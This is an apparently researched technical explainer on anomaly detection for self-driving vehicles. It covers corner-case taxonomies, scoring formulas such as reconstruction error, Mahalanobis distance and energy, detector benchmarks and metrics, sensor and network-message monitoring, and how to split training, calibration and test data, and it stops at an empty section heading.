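# Deploying anomaly detection in autonomous vehicles: data, latency, validation, certification and human oversight

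## What anomaly detection is for in a self-driving vehicle

Anomaly detection means automatically finding data that depart from an expected pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find failing machines. In a self-driving vehicle, an anomaly is an input, object, scene, behaviour or internal state that the designers did not plan for or that the training data did not contain. An anomaly detector runs while the vehicle drives, scores how unusual the current situation is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. The vehicle can then slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

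An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. It relies on neural networks to interpret camera images and other sensor data, and these networks learn their behaviour from recorded examples instead of written rules. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a network's limits are hard to locate because nobody writes an explicit specification for it, and that sensor data vary too much for anyone to validate it in all the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. Some failures will therefore survive testing, and a runtime monitor, a component that checks another during operation, is a way to catch them on the road.

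### One object, from the camera to the brakes

Suppose a roll of carpet wrapped in plastic has fallen from a van and lies across the lane of a city street. It is too large to drive over, and the vehicle's software has no category for it. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives lost cargo as one of the classic examples of a "corner case", the field's other term for an anomaly.

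Engineers usually describe driving software as a chain of stages. In the sensing stage, cameras record images, radar measures reflected radio waves, and lidar uses laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. Perception turns these measurements into a description of the surroundings. One network may assign every pixel of the image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian (semantic segmentation), while another draws boxes around objects and labels them (object detection). Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, lists similar driving subtasks, though not as a chain: detecting and classifying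 objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and controlling motion. In some newer designs, a single network covers several stages, which blurs the boundaries between them.

The carpet fits none of the classes used in perception, and the segmentation network may label its pixels as road. Prediction then receives no object, planning selects a path through the carpet, and control follows that path precisely. If the network labels the carpet as a car instead, the vehicle will probably brake, although prediction may include the possibility that the "car" drives off. The vehicle can collide even if every stage after perception works as intended. Traditional safety monitors offer little protection against this because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, they check the system's decisions but often rely on its perception being correct.

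A detector can sit at several points in the chain. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, distinguish three positions around a perception network:

- At the input, a monitor compares the image itself with the kind of image in the training data. This works for obvious anomalies and less well for subtle ones.
- Inside the network, a monitor checks whether the intermediate values that the carpet produces lie within the range that training images produced. Such monitors reveal more about the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power.
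- At the output, a monitor examines the labels and their confidence values. This is simple, and it fails when the network is wrong with high confidence.

Monitors can also run later in the driving pipeline. They can compare sensors with each other and raise an alarm when, for example, lidar detects a solid object where the camera network has labelled road. They can also compare road users' predicted movements with their actual ones, or the vehicle's motion with the controller's commands. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

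These checks only need to detect that something is there which the software cannot interpret, without identifying it as a carpet. In SAE International's example of what may follow, a driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A person at a distance looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

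### The kinds of anomaly

A carpet is an example of one kind of anomaly, the unknown object. Five other kinds matter for deployment, and they require different data and detectors.

Sensors can fail or degrade even when the street is ordinary. For cameras, *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists dead pixels, a broken lens, dirt on the lens and overexposure. Lidar can have laser errors.

An unusual scene combines known things in a way that does not appear in the training data, such as an overturned truck or a crowd filling the roadway. Even if an object detector labels every element correctly, the software may still misinterpret the scene.

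Unusual behaviour of road users is even harder to detect, because it often shows only over time or in the relation between people. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a dataset with 15 classes of socially complex anomalies, uses the example of a child running away from a parent. The scene is anomalous because the child is unsupervised, moving away from the adult and close to a road, even though the child's speed is unremarkable.

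A vehicle can also leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light, speed and area for which the manufacturer designed the ADS. One ODD might consist of motorways in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Ordinary snow would put the vehicle outside this ODD, but the carpet could appear on a clear day while the vehicle is still within it. The boundary is not always sharp. In another of SAE International's examples, lane markings disappear for a short stretch, and the ADS continues with the help of a digital map and the vehicle ahead. If the markings disappear for longer, the ADS requests that a person take over.

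The last kind of anomaly arises inside the vehicle, whose computers exchange messages over an internal network. A failing computer may send wrong values or none, and an intruder may insert forged messages, such as a false wheel speed. A detector for this kind examines message traffic rather than camera images.

Perception research mostly sorts anomalies instead by how hard they are to detect. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) arranges the methods it surveys by five corner-case levels. The survey is a common reference for this scheme, but it credits the levels to earlier work by Breitenstein and others. The examples below come from a list that Breitenstein and colleagues compiled later.

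| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of an image | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The appearance of the surroundings as a whole | Piles of snow; traffic on the left after a drive through the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A thing of an unknown kind | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree on the street; a demonstration |
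| Scenario | A course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

Detection gets harder from the top row to the bottom. At the scenario level, Breitenstein and colleagues also distinguish unfamiliarity from danger. Overtaking a cyclist is familiar but risky, and joining a motorway may be new to the software without adding danger. The scenario with the person behind the trailer is both unexpected and dangerous.

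The levels do not cover faults or intrusions in the vehicle's network, which a deployed vehicle also needs to detect, and Bogdoll and colleagues leave sensor faults, pixel-level cases and deliberate attacks out of their survey. A later extension by Florian Heidecker and others added lidar and radar. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) sets out layers for the sensor, the content and the course of events, and a "method layer" for cases in which a model fails because its training data were incomplete.

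A more basic objection is that the levels rest on examples that people find unusual, which may not be unusual in a network's training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that a traffic jam counts as an anomaly under one such scheme, although BMW and Daimler have systems that drive only in traffic jams. They propose defining corner cases by training data coverage. A new sample with sensor data x and labels y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of sensor data and labels in the training set. In a *semantic* case, the label is missing from the training data but the image as a whole resembles the training images, as with the carpet. In a *covariate* case, the labels appear in the training data but the image as a whole is unlike the training images, as in fog.

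Under this definition, an anomaly is relative to a particular training set. Two vehicles on the same street can face different anomalies, and fog stops being one once the developers have added enough foggy images. This seems the better basis for deciding what a given detector should flag. However, the definition applies only to single samples, so it doesn't cover sequences, where the levels are most useful. In the seconds before a person steps out from behind a trailer, for example, each image may look normal. Schmidt and colleagues leave such sequences to future work.

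### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

It might seem that a network could simply report low confidence when it meets a carpet. The usual design of a classifier works against this. For each class k on its fixed list, the network computes a raw score z_k, and a function called softmax converts the scores into values that resemble probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The values always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so no share is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores. In a network with the classes car, road and pedestrian, scores of 6, 1 and 0 give "car" a confidence of about 99%. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 give the same confidence, although each score is 10 lower. If the carpet resembles a car slightly more than it resembles any other listed class, the output can look like a certain identification.

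Training alone does not correct this. The network learns features that separate the listed classes in the training images. Outside those images, as Schotschneider and colleagues explain, it extrapolates the patterns it has learned instead of registering uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues cite a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct label to assign to those pixels. Detection methods therefore look for signals other than the top confidence value, or train the network to produce a more useful confidence value.

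Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data, are harmless, and that some familiar inputs are unsafe. At the time of their survey, the best segmentation model on Cityscapes scored 84.5% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, so it made errors even on test images of the same kind as its training images. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, which is closer to what safety requires.

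### Faults, and insufficiencies with nothing broken

In the carpet example, the camera delivers a sharp image, the computer runs without error, and the software executes as its developers wrote it. The vehicle would pass any check of its own hardware because it has no defect in the ordinary sense. A dead radar, by contrast, is a component that has stopped working, and a self-test or a second sensor can reveal it. SAE International calls a fault like the dead radar a system failure, a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. The carpet exposes what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, which Schotschneider and colleagues quote as one "inherent in the system that may lead to hazards". Engineers handle faults under ISO 26262 and insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

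A recall in 2026 illustrates the difference. On April 20 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove at reduced speed into a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit. *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes the recall documents as saying that on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, according to *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business). An insufficiency in the software, unlike a worn part, is present in every copy. As the documents describe it, the weak point was the vehicle's response to the flooded lane, not its detection. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (2026), the company used weather controls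 and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooded fast roads while it worked on a final remedy, in effect making the ODD smaller.

### Who has to react to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if a person or the system acts on it, and the level of automation determines which. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the person and the system.

At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system steers, controls speed, or both, while the driver supervises it at all times and must respond to the carpet whether or not an alarm sounds. At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task within its ODD. The person, called the fallback user, may stop supervising but must remain ready to take over on request. The ADS must continue to drive for at least several seconds after the request, so an alarm that comes when the carpet is one second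 away is too late for a handover.

At Level 4, no person has to respond. The ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill in a suitable place. A remote assistant may advise the ADS, as with the empty bag, but the ADS keeps driving. Level 5 works the same way without the restriction to an ODD. The levels describe the role the design assigns to a person, which the person might not fulfil. For example, a Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone must still react.

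### Two errors and five conditions

A detector can raise a false alarm in a situation the vehicle could have handled normally, or miss an anomaly that called for an alarm. Missing the carpet may cause a collision, while a false alarm may cause a needless stop in moving traffic, a blocked lane or a pointless call to an operator. A vehicle that stopped for every object its sensors registered would miss very few anomalies, but Ferreira and colleagues reject this as too conservative because the vehicle would hardly be available. A more sensitive alarm setting on a given detector generally reduces missed anomalies but increases false alarms. The number of errors also depends on what the developers want to detect. An alarm for the empty bag is correct if the target is anything unfamiliar, but false if the target is danger.

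Whether a detector can go into service depends on data, time, testing, approval and people. Developers need recordings of normal driving and of anomalies, which are by definition scarce. The alarm has to come early enough for the vehicle to respond, and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Testers have to show that the detector works on events they may never have recorded. Authorities or, in the United States, manufacturers have to establish that the vehicle meets the applicable rules. These rules are changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The proposal for one of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulation, track and real-road tests, a documented safety case (a structured argument, with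 evidence, that the system is acceptably safe), and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including road types, weather and lighting, and to report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. Any driver, fallback user or remote assistant who has to respond to an alarm needs enough time and information to act on it.

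## How detectors turn sensor data into an anomaly score

The anomaly score is the number that a detector compares with its alarm threshold. Some detectors give one score to a whole image. Others score every pixel, lidar point or object, which also shows where the anomaly is. What a score measures depends largely on where the detector gets its data. Schotschneider and colleagues distinguish three sources, which are the input of a perception network, its internal values and its output. Each source calls for different formulas, and each formula misses different kinds of anomalies.

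### At the input: reconstruction error

An input monitor works on the raw image and ignores what the perception network makes of it. A common tool is the autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder e compresses an image y into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder d rebuilds the image from them. Developers train the pair on normal driving only, so it learns to rebuild ordinary streets. The score is the average squared difference between the image and its copy:

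r(y) = ‖y − d(e(y))‖² / (H · W · C)

Here H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this score on a small camera-driven model car. They average it over several frames so that a flicker in exposure does not cause a spike. They then rescale it using the mean and standard deviation from normal driving, so that values at or below the mean become 0 and values two or more standard deviations above it become 1.

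The formula measures how hard an image is to rebuild, which is only loosely related to danger. A distant object covers few pixels, so it barely changes the average. A decoder that generalises well may also rebuild the roll of carpet almost perfectly, which keeps the score low.

Resynthesis, a variant that Bogdoll and colleagues describe, compares the camera image with a new street image that a generator produces from the perception network's segmentation map alone. If the network has labelled a carpet on the road as road, the generated image shows bare road where the camera image shows the carpet. Colours and textures differ everywhere between the two images, so subtracting one from the other would flag nearly everything. Another network therefore has to learn which differences indicate an anomaly.

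### Inside the network: distance from the training data

Between input and output, a perception network computes vectors of intermediate values called features. Checking each feature against its range in training, as described earlier, ignores how features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d_k(f) = √[(f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)]

In this formula, f is the feature vector of the new input and μ_k is the mean feature vector of the training examples of class k. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class.

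An invented example shows what this adds to the softmax confidence explained earlier. Suppose a network has two classes, car and road, and two features. The first feature, f₁, responds to a bulky outline, and the second, f₂, to a crumpled surface. In training, cars cluster around (2, 0) and road around (−2, 0). Within each class, f₁ has a standard deviation of 1, f₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Because f₂ doesn't help distinguish cars from road, the network learns to give it no weight and computes raw scores of 2f₁ for car and −2f₁ for road.

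The carpet arrives with features (1.5, 3). Its raw scores are 3 and −3, and softmax gives "car" a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. The distance to the car cluster is

√[(1.5 − 2)²/1² + (3 − 0)²/0.5²] = √36.25 ≈ 6.0

and the distance to the road cluster is about 6.9. If the features of real cars follow a normal distribution, 99% of them lie within a distance of about 3.0. The carpet is therefore far from everything in the training data, although the network is almost certain that it is a car.

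The method works here because the features still carry information about the crumpled surface. If an earlier layer had discarded it, the carpet's features would have resembled those of cars. The formula also assumes that each class forms a single ellipsoid, but real classes may not. With hundreds of features, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from limited data. Mao and colleagues apply the distance to only 12 features and still add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the calculation stable.

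### At the output: softmax, energy and disagreement

An output monitor needs only the network's final values. The oldest score of this kind uses the maximum softmax probability:

s = 1 − max_k p_k

For the carpet it is 0.0025, which looks entirely normal. Softmax also discards the absolute level of the raw scores, as explained earlier. The energy score keeps it:

E = −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Higher energy indicates a less familiar input. In the earlier example, softmax gives the same confidence for both sets of scores, but the energy is about −6.0 for the scores 6, 1 and 0 and about +4.0 for the scores −4, −9 and −10. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a training method that pushes familiar examples towards negative energy and artificial outliers towards positive energy.

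However, the energy score also fails in the two-feature example. The carpet has the same energy as a genuine car with features (1.5, 0), about −3.0, because neither raw score depends on the second feature. Any score computed only from the last layer's outputs cannot recover information that the layer discards.

A third approach is to ask several networks. Developers train M networks from different random starting points, run all of them on the same image, and measure how far their answers diverge:

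D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Here p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the output of network m, and p̄ is the average output. H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Suppose one network is 99% sure of "car" and another is 99% sure of "road". The average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, while each network has an entropy of 0.06, so D is about 0.64. If both networks report an even split, D is 0 because they agree, even though each is uncertain. The score therefore measures only disagreement, which tends to be large where the training data did not determine the answer.

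Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off. Both methods multiply the computation required. They also fail when all the networks make the same mistake, which can easily happen if they were trained on the same images.

### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

Comparing detectors requires a measure that does not depend on one particular threshold. Three are standard, and they can rank the same detectors differently.

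AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

FPR95 is the share of normal cases wrongly flagged at the point on that curve where the threshold catches 95% of anomalies, so a lower value is better.

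Average precision (AP) uses precision, the share of flagged cases that really are anomalies, and recall, the share of anomalies caught. Lowering the threshold step by step gives

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n

where P_n and R_n are precision and recall at step n. A random score has an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data, so the same AP can be a poor result on one dataset and an excellent one on another.

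The choice of measure matters because anomalies are rare. Suppose 1,000 pixels in a million-pixel image belong to an unknown object. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% flags 950 of the object's pixels along with 9,990 normal ones, so less than 9% of the flagged pixels are anomalous. Its AUROC would still be at least 0.94. None of the measures gives the number of alarms per hour of driving, which also depends on the frame rate and on how the software groups flagged pixels.

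### Unknown objects in camera images

Most published road-anomaly detectors score pixels. The two strongest recent examples on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark start from different positions around the network.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses internal features. Two large image networks, trained on unlabelled photographs, turn each patch of the image into feature vectors. Another type of network, a normalising flow, then estimates the probability density of these vectors under each of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A patch with low density under every class gets a high anomaly score. This is the same idea as the Mahalanobis distance, but the flow can fit a class of almost any shape, not just an ellipsoid.

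Patch scores are noisy, so the method averages them within object outlines drawn by SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model. It then resets the score to the minimum wherever SAM3 labels the image as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road, but an object that SAM3 mislabels as road also gets the minimum score.

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) computes 1 minus the highest softmax class probability for each pixel. An added branch of the network then examines the patches where this value exceeds 0.1. An object that the network labels with high confidence falls outside those patches, so the branch probably misses some of the same anomalies that a softmax score misses.

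The branch also learns from artificial anomalies. A common method, also used in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is to paste objects from ordinary photographs into street images. Mu and colleagues argue that this teaches a detector to look for unusual textures, so they add about 6,000 images in which objects from the street scenes themselves, such as roadside items, stand on the road. With these images, AP on the RoadAnomaly test set rose from 92.08% to 94.13%.

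The table gives the main results. AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack are the two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and ISSU is a larger benchmark with its own training images.

| Test | Detector | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | Mu and colleagues | 96.59 | 2.51 | Mostly large anomalies anywhere in the scene; training included artificial anomalies |
| ObstacleTrack | Delić and colleagues | 95.5 | 0.04 | Small obstacles on the road; training on Cityscapes without anomalies |
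| ISSU, road obstacles | Delić and colleagues | 87.4 | 4.4 | Temporal subset; training on ISSU images |
| ISSU, road anomalies | Delić and colleagues | 54.2 | 19.0 | Temporal subset; training on ISSU images |
| ISSU, road anomalies | Delić and colleagues | 28.7 | 20.4 | Temporal subset; training on Cityscapes |

*SAFe* reaches 95.9% AP on SegmentMeIfYouCan's AnomalyTrack (first row), but less than a third of that on a different set of road anomalies when its training images come from elsewhere (last row). UNO, an older detector, has a higher AP in this last test, 37.2%, but its FPR95 is 92.4%, so it would have to flag almost all normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

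A change to a detector can also improve its AP while worsening its FPR95. On the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, another benchmark with small objects on the road, the two SAM3 steps raised the AP of *SAFe* from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. For a vehicle that must not miss obstacles, the increase in FPR95 could matter more.

Small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one detector is better than another, because papers can list different scores for the same detector. For RbA, an established detector, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 90.9% on AnomalyTrack, while Delić and colleagues list 94.5%. For PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, they list 93.55% and 40.6% respectively. The two papers cite different versions of PixOOD, a 2026 journal article and a 2024 conference paper, which may explain the gap. Plain formulas do worse than the newer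 methods. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP on Lost & Found of 56.57% for the Mahalanobis distance and 93.12% for its own method.

Pixel scores can also hide how many objects a detector finds, because one overturned truck has more pixels than a hundred pieces of debris. Scores that count whole regions are much lower. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, leading detectors have a pixel AP above 90, while the detector in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scores between about 49 and 73 out of 100 on the region-level measures.

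Another benchmark, OoDIS, requires the detector to locate each object separately. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports an AP of 87.5% for isolated obstacles on the road, counting a detection as correct if it overlaps the true object by at least half. On the more varied anomaly images, a version of the same detector with a standard backbone network reaches only 35.8%.

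Test results also depend on which parts of the image are scored. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the usual protocol for Lost and Found ignores everything except road and sidewalk, so a false alarm on a building doesn't count against the detector. Mu and colleagues show examples of such errors, in which their detector flagged a carriage and distant mountains.

### Lidar and comparisons between sensors

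Lidar gives every return a position in space, so a lidar detector can report exactly where an unknown object lies. But small objects produce very few returns. In the validation scans of the Spotting the Unexpected (STU) benchmark, only 87,499 of roughly 194 million points between 2.5 and 50 metres from the vehicle belong to anomalies.

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds camera information to an existing lidar detector, LIDO. The method divides the ground around the vehicle into 25-centimetre cells. For each cell that contains lidar points, it retrieves relevant content from eight camera images and uses it to adjust the features of those points. It caps the adjustment at 10% of the length of the original feature vector, so LIDO's scoring formula, which expects lidar features, still works, and a broken camera can have only a limited effect. In tests with missing, corrupted or misaligned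 camera images, the detector still performed better than with lidar alone.

AP rose from 27.54% to 35.67%, and FPR95 fell from 34.85% to 10.61%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the lidar network to normal scans from the benchmark, which accounts for part of the gain. Camera information adds 5.65 points of AP over that adapted network. Even after the improvement, a detector set to catch 95% of the anomalous points also flags 20.55 million normal ones, or roughly 250 false points for every true one. Later software would have to group and filter these points before they could justify braking.

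A cross-sensor consistency check, such as the earlier comparison of lidar with camera labels, scores how much two sensors' descriptions of the scene conflict, rather than merging their data. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a related check that needs only one camera. It compares the edges in the image with those in the network's depth estimate and segmentation. The edges should coincide, but they tend not to when the image has been deliberately manipulated.

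Checks that compare two sources of sensor data do not need examples of anomalies. They miss errors that both sources share, and they raise false alarms when something harmless, such as glass or spray, makes the sensors disagree.

### Tracked objects over time

A single image cannot show that an object's speed has jumped implausibly. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the tracks that the perception system produces, which record each road user's position, speed and heading over time. An existing lidar-based method detected and tracked the objects in nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second.

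JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. During training, the software hides four moments of a track. An encoder converts the incomplete track into vectors, and a smaller network predicts the vectors for the hidden moments. A second encoder produces the target vectors from the complete track. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, which helps prevent the encoders from giving every track the same vector. Because the networks predict vectors instead of exact positions, they can ignore irrelevant detail. Training doesn't require anyone to label anomalies.

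Only the first encoder runs during operation. It produces 32 numbers for each moment of a track, and the monitor keeps the highest value each number reaches over time. A standard outlier method then compares these 32 highest values with those of 18,253 tracks from the training data.

Fertig and colleagues knew of no public driving dataset with labelled anomalies of this kind, so they created anomalies by adding an error of about 5 m/s to the speed at one moment of a test track. They mixed the altered tracks with an equal number of unaltered ones. The outlier method that performed best on most measures had an AUROC of 0.877 and an FPR95 of 52.8%. The same method had an AUROC of 0.594 on the raw tracks. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of normal tracks, the monitor detected 23.4% of the altered ones, and at 5% it detected 52.9%.

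Fertig and colleagues conclude that the framework remains functional within a strict budget for false alarms. That seems generous for a monitor that misses three out of four errors at the 1% setting. The errors were also large. A jump of 5 m/s between samples half a second apart implies an extra acceleration of 10 m/s², about as much as the hardest braking on a dry road. A simple limit on plausible acceleration would have been a useful comparison, but the baselines only apply the same outlier methods to raw tracks. One of those methods, a Gaussian mixture model, did better on the raw tracks at the 1% setting (14.8% against 11.4%).

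The monitor may still be good enough for its purpose. It flags tracks for later analysis, so that developers can find situations missing from their data, and does not trigger a manoeuvre.

### Sensor health and network messages

Sensor mountings can also vibrate as they wear, and a module can supply temperatures in Celsius to software that expects Fahrenheit, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Detectors for such faults often score the data stream as a whole. One lidar method in the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues trains a network to place dry-weather scans close to a central point and rainy scans away from it, then uses the distance from that point as the score. On simulated data, the score's correlation with rainfall intensity reached 0.82.

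A camera-based score can reflect steering faults indirectly, because a car with faulty steering drifts until its camera view becomes unusual and the reconstruction error rises. Mao and colleagues tested their model car with a steering bias and processing delays, as well as darkness and blur. They also built a separate score from 12 values that describe the steering commands and the predictions of a learned model of the car's motion. Because the camera-based score already responded to the drift, the separate score added little to the calibration of the car's safety predictions. On a public road, the reconstruction error could rise too late, whereas a direct check of the control commands does not have to wait for the drift.

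Detectors for the vehicle's internal network use simpler data. Many control messages carry a fixed identifier and repeat at regular intervals. A monitor can learn the normal interval and value range for each identifier and score deviations from them. Forged wheel-speed messages sent alongside the genuine ones shorten the interval, and a failed computer leaves a gap. An intruder who silences the real sender and copies its timing passes the timing check, so the monitor also has to compare values across messages, such as wheel speed with measured acceleration.

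### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All the benchmark scores above measure whether a detector finds unfamiliar things, not whether it finds the driving software's mistakes. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but hardly covered by the training images. A third sign can be in the training images, but the model has failed to learn it because of the way its developers trained it. A monitor that measures distance from the training data has a good chance of flagging the first two signs but would score the third as normal.

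Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can miss most of a perception network's serious errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vehicle records 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, and that its perception network makes a serious error on 40 of the unfamiliar images and on 1% of the others. The network would make 139 serious errors, 40 on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. The detector would raise 100 alarms, 60 of them for images that the network had handled correctly, and would miss the 99 errors on familiar images.

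Context can make a familiar object dangerous even when the network labels it correctly. In Mu and colleagues' example, a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. Their rearranged training images address this case, but their detector also flagged harmless mountains because they were unfamiliar. Some benchmarks reduce this second problem by defining anomalies more narrowly. *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark, counts only unknown physical obstacles that pose a risk of collision or hinder navigation, and puts unlisted roadside fixtures such as bus shelters in a separate class. This excludes many harmless unfamiliar objects but does not address errors on familiar ones.

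Catching those errors requires a monitor that responds to the perception network's failures. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one that checks a lidar detector's internal values for patterns that accompany missed objects. Patterns in early layers were more informative than those in the last layer. Ensemble disagreement can also help, since networks may disagree about a familiar but difficult image. To know whether such a monitor works, developers have to test it against the recorded mistakes of the network it supervises, and repeat the test whenever they retrain that network.

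## The data needed to build and calibrate a detector

Every anomaly score depends on recorded data. The class means and the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, for example, come from recordings of ordinary driving. Building a detector and showing that it works takes up to four sets of data with separate jobs:

- Normal driving data define what is familiar. Developers use them to train the perception network and fit the score. They should cover the whole ODD, including harmless things that rarely appear.
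- Stand-in anomalies give a detector examples of the unfamiliar during training. Nobody can collect the real unknowns in advance, so developers use substitutes, such as animals pasted into street images. Detectors that learn only from normal driving do not need this set.
- Calibration data, which developers keep out of training, serve to choose the alarm threshold and other settings.
- Test data serve only to measure the finished detector. Ideally, people outside the development team collect them.

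*DriveOSS* divides its 52 drives this way. It uses nine drives without anomalies for training and ten to check how well a network recognises known classes. Another 17 drives, with anomalies, are used to set the threshold, which then stays fixed for the 16 test drives. The drives with anomalies follow different routes from those without, which makes it harder for a detector to exploit backgrounds it has already seen. The benchmark has no stand-ins because its detectors train only on normal data.

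Calibration data can also contain too few examples from important driving conditions. The drives in snow contain only 12,898 of the 366,288 anomalous lidar points in the 17 calibration drives, or 3.5%. A threshold that catches 95% of all the anomalous points could therefore miss every one recorded in snow. Developers would have to check each condition separately, but for snow they would have data from only two drives.

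### Leaks between the sets

If anomalies get into the normal driving data, the detector learns to treat them as familiar. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, point to this risk in CODA, which takes its anomalies from existing driving datasets. CODA counts traffic cones and barriers as anomalies, but they may also appear in the training data. Detectors also tend to be highly sensitive to objects such as parking meters and utility boxes, which are visible in the training data but have no label of their own. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore leave these objects out of the scoring, but a deployed detector would still raise alarms for them.

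If the stand-in anomalies used to build the detector resemble the test anomalies, the test measures how well the detector recognises kinds of anomaly it has already seen. If the calibration data are also used for testing, the threshold is fitted to the peculiarities of that sample, and the detector appears to perform better than it will on the road. Comparing many versions of a detector on the test data and keeping the best one also inflates the result. It is easy to fail to keep calibration and test data separate. Hodge and colleagues, for example, describe using a single dataset both to tune a supervised detector's parameters and to evaluate the trained model.

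Video makes leaks between training and test data harder to notice. Two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies in both sets. Splitting by drive avoids this, and splitting by location also keeps the same backgrounds from appearing in both. Similar frames also add little independent evidence. Street Obstacle Sequences, a dataset of objects on roads, has 1,129 labelled images from only 20 video sequences, so it provides much less evidence than 1,129 independent encounters would.

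Wrong labels make detection worse even when the sets are separate. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and others, who trained classifiers on unreliable labels and then applied 20 detection methods. Performance dropped clearly overall, and many methods could not distinguish familiar images that the classifier had misclassified from unfamiliar ones.

### Real, pasted and simulated anomalies

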